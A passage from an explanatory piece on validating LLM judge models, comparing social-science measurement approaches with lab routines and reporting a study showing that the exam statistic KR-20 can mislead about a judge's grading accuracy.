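The social-science approach also has drawbacks. It requires more work and more people than a labelled dataset does, and there is no agreed point at which a measurement is valid enough, which Wallach and colleagues call one of the trickiest parts of the process. Validity also has to be checked again in each new context. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the same theory to judge models, likewise recommends assessing them in the context of each use. A developer whose supplier retires a grader next month also needs a set of stored answers and a limit on acceptable change, which the laboratory routine is better at providing.

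Wallach and colleagues warn against simply giving AI systems tests designed for people. Evaluators should be equally careful about treating judge models as human examiners. An exam board can hire examiners who trained in different places and average their marks, but the votes of ten judge models may provide only as much information as three or four independent votes.

Statistics from exam theory can also mislead. KR-20, for example, measures whether pupils who do well on some questions also do well on the rest. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short science answers against checklists of ten points. The correct marks were known because Zhu had constructed the answers. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.522 for the model's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones, even though the model got 4.7% of the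 points wrong.

KR-20 mostly reflects the answers being graded. In simulations with the same error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Exam theory can separate the effects of examiners and pupils when several examiners mark the same work, but not when there is a single judge with a single prompt. Zhu concludes that assessing the judge requires either correct labels or several versions of the prompt. Checked against correct labels, the judge gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing but refused credit for only 0.1% of those that were there. Calibration against labelled answers provides these same two error rates.
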